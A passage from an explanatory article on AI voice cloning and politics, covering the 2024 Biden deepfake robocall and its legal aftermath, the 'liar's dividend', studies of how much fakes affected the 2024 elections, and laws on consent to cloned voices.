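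A company's checks also can't cover software that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download the Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 models, for example, and use them without opening an account. Chatterbox comes from Resemble AI, one of the two companies in the Consumer Reports review that required users to do more than tick a box.

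## The warning about elections and public figures, checked against later events

### The political warning on air

O'Sullivan's second warning was about politics. In the studio with Anderson Cooper, O'Sullivan asked CNN viewers to consider the role audio had played in earlier campaigns and scandals, and mentioned the Watergate tapes, the "Romney tape" and the Access Hollywood tape. The Watergate tapes, which President Richard Nixon secretly recorded in the White House, helped force him to resign in 1974. In 2012 a hidden camera recorded Mitt Romney, then running for president, telling donors that 47 per cent of Americans depended on the government. In the Access Hollywood tape, released a month before the 2016 election, Donald Trump bragged about kissing and groping women without their consent. On CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), O'Sullivan said the risk applied to elections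 around the world as well as the 2024 US election.

All three recordings were genuine. They show why someone might forge a damaging tape, and why a politician might call a real one fake. Hany Farid made the second point in the filmed piece, saying that once anything can be fake, "anybody can deny reality". This is the *liar's dividend*, the advantage of being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that fakes are possible. Farid also said that his field had not fully come to grips with its responsibility.

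Political voice clones were already circulating. CNN played one of President Joe Biden asking an audience to choose between bacon and video games. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) had described fake clips of Biden and Hillary Clinton reading the same transphobic text, and one of Bill Gates claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS. ElevenLabs responded by restricting voice cloning to users who gave payment details, and said it could trace any clip to the person who made it.

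Someone soon cloned Cooper's voice for political purposes too. In May 2023, after Trump's CNN town hall, Trump and Donald Trump Jr. shared a nine-second video in which a fake Cooper crudely praised his performance. According to Popular Science's *Trump shares AI-altered fake clip of Anderson Cooper*, Trump Jr. wrote "I'm told this is real" but added "who knows these days". Twitter users attached a note identifying it as fake. One commenter replied that it was the truth whether real or not, so exposing a fake does not necessarily make people who like its message reject it.

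### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal agency that regulates US phone companies, contains the full message. The voice said Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It told people to save their vote for November, when Democrats would need it, and said voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Trump again. But people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

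Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose client Dean Phillips was a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, organised the calls. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) notes that Phillips did not know about the scheme. Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to a New Orleans magician on the morning before the calls. The magician used ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later, and Kramer's father paid $150 for them. A calling company placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on the Sunday. CNN later reported on the magician on *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees*, the programme that first aired O'Sullivan's test.

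Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, so the calls displayed a number belonging to a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading an effort to get voters to write in Biden's name. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. Replying to people was the main weakness of O'Sullivan's clone, and Kramer's recorded message didn't have to do it.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, helped identify the software. As Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg, Pindrop removed noise and silence from a recording, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs, which traced the user and suspended the account. When Bloomberg gave ElevenLabs' own detector a recording of the call, it had estimated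 a 2 per cent chance that the voice came from ElevenLabs, but its estimate for Pindrop's cleaned version was 84 per cent.

ElevenLabs could therefore trace clips, which helped after the calls had gone out, but its checks had not stopped the user from cloning a sitting president. Its rules at the time allowed clones of politicians if the parody was clear to listeners. This supports Farid's complaint about responsibility, and other companies had the same problem. Later in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made 240 attempts to imitate well-known politicians with six cloning tools, and about 80 per cent were convincing. By then ElevenLabs blocked clones of the American and British politicians in the test, but not of those from the EU.

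### What happened to Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID. That offence does not depend on a call's content, so Kramer could have been fined even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced charges of voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. At the trial in June 2025, Kramer admitted orchestrating the message but testified that it was a wake-up call about AI. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and he was not a declared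 candidate in that primary. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

The civic group League of Women Voters and three voters also sued. The U.S. District Court (2025) considered their claims under the federal Voting Rights Act, a federal robocall law and two New Hampshire election laws. Lingo and two other companies settled. Kramer did not respond, and the court found against him by default on all four counts, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that helped the plaintiffs. In November 2025 the judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the damages or the FCC fine.

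The civil judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Kramer never gave that court the arguments that had apparently persuaded the jury. No one has shown that the calls kept many people from voting, and Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes.

### How much fakes affected the 2024 elections

Researchers found less disruption in 2024 than many had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections that Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when campaigns used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI. A human mimic could probably have recorded Kramer's script, too.

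Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but warned that there was too little data to be sure.

One reason for the limited effect may be that cloned voices give political liars another method without making their lies more believable. In an experiment by the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, deepfake videos convinced nearly half of participants that a political scandal had occurred, but invented text headlines and fake audio worked about as well.

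These findings apply best to material that many people saw. Fact-checkers can find copies of a public video, but they may have nothing to check after a phone call unless someone recorded it. The effect of even a widely shared fake can be hard to judge. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Šimečka's party lost, and some news coverage treated the recording as a possible cause. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case, cautioned against that conclusion because distrust of institutions and disinformation from politicians were already widespread in Slovakia.

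### Impersonation since 2024

Some later impostors targeted officials rather than voters. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April to try to get into the accounts of their targets, many of whom were current or former officials. In June someone used a fake version of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice on the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post. These cases resemble O'Sullivan's call more than the Biden robocall does, because the impostors chose individuals who had reason to take the supposed caller seriously.

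In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ, spread on Facebook. It appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and RTÉ journalists reporting that the vote would not go ahead. Connolly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters, and Meta removed it. She won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes, so the video did not decide the election, although it could have kept some people at home.

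The Irish video and the Biden robocall both told a candidate's supporters that voting was pointless, a lie they had to believe only until the polls closed. Neither fake invented a scandal, so they were not much like the secret tapes O'Sullivan had mentioned.

In November 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking a Georgia Senate seat in the 2026 US midterms, released a deepfake video of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. The AI version of Ossoff defended a government shutdown and said he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff had not said this. Unlike Kramer, who used someone else's phone number, the campaign did not hide that it was the source. Viewers who recognised the video as an attack advertisement had a clue that it might not be genuine, but people who saw only a copied clip might not have had that clue.

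### Denying genuine recordings

O'Sullivan's example of the liar's dividend was the Access Hollywood tape. Mediaite paraphrased O'Sullivan as saying that voice cloning could let Trump claim the tape was fake. Trump had already claimed this years before the technology was widely available.

Trump acknowledged the *Access Hollywood* tape and apologised when it came out in October 2016. But CBS News' *Why are we talking about the Access Hollywood tape again?* cites a New York Times report that Trump told a Republican senator the following January, "we don't think that was my voice." *In questioning authenticity of 'Access Hollywood' tape* (Klein, 2017) reports that ABC News confirmed Trump had been questioning the tape in private, and points out that nobody had offered any evidence for the theory. The host of *Access Hollywood*, Natalie Morales, replied on air that the tape was "very real",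 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported. Arianne Zucker, an actress who appears in the tape, also said it was authentic.

That denial was easy to rebut because of Trump's earlier apology, a witness and a broadcaster willing to vouch for the recording. An anonymous leak of a private phone call might have none of these. ElevenLabs also failed to recognise its own software in the Biden robocall, which shows that a detector may be little help when the only recording is poor.

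Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the American Political Science Review. Between 2020 and 2022 they ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched videos of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that it was hard to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters. For comparison, other participants saw an apology or no response.

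Calling a written story misinformation increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party. It worked better than apologising or staying silent, but the denials had little effect against video. They did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The results support Farid's warning with an important limit, but the limit may not last. Participants answered before cheap cloning tools were common, when video was harder to fake. The experiments also did not test audio alone, the usual form of a leaked phone call. The 2026 test of 1,768 listeners described earlier found that people have since become more likely to mistake genuine speech for fake, which could make denials more effective.

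In September 2025, Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window at the White House was probably made with AI, although the press office had indicated that it was real and explained that a contractor was doing maintenance. Trump then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. A year earlier, during the presidential campaign, he had claimed that Kamala Harris used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and Farid found no sign of AI in a photograph of the crowd.

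### Consent and the law on cloned voices

CNN did not say whether O'Sullivan had asked Cooper or Wolf Blitzer before cloning their voices. Alisyn Camerota told CNN viewers that "the team tells me that they've done my voice", which suggests the producers made the clone before telling Camerota. The filmed piece also included clones of Leonardo DiCaprio and of Walter White, Bryan Cranston's character in *Breaking Bad*.

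The film-maker Scott Mann objected to the DiCaprio clip on *First Move*, telling CNN that "he hasn't given his consent to that" and calling it a big problem that needed regulation. Mann had a commercial interest as co-founder of Flawless, a company that uses AI to match actors' lips to dubbed dialogue. But he identified a harm that O'Sullivan's two warnings leave out, which is that a person may not want software to speak in their voice even if every listener knows it is fake.

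US law only partly protects people against voice cloning. At the end of 2025, federal law gave people no general right to control clones of their voices. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create one. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers simulated voices, and California courts have long allowed famous singers to sue advertisers who use a soundalike. News reports usually have more freedom than advertisements. In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices cover AI clones, but those rules require consent only from the person receiving the call.

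More than half of US states had laws on political deepfakes by 2025. These laws face challenges on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge struck down two California laws that August. The Trump administration was considering ways to pressure states to stop regulating AI, a policy that attorneys general from 36 states opposed, according to Insurance Journal.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfakes they publish, with lighter duties for satire and art. Companies must also make their software mark its output in a way computers can detect, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give existing products more time. The Act does not require the consent of the person imitated. EU data protection law may, because a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data and anyone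 using it needs a legal basis. Consent is one of several such bases, and journalists have exemptions.

These rules apply in Ireland too. CNN told its viewers which voices were fake, so the broadcast would probably meet the AI Act's disclosure requirement. It is less clear whether the phone call would, because the Act requires disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to the fake, and O'Sullivan's parents learned the truth only at the end.

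Irish law covers some harmful uses of a clone. A scammer who uses one to get money can be prosecuted for deception under a 2001 fraud law, and a 2020 law against sharing intimate images without consent includes altered images. Neither law gives people a general right over their voice. In 2025 Malcolm Byrne, a member of the Irish parliament, introduced the Protection of Voice and Image Bill, which would make it an offence to exploit someone's voice or likeness without their consent.
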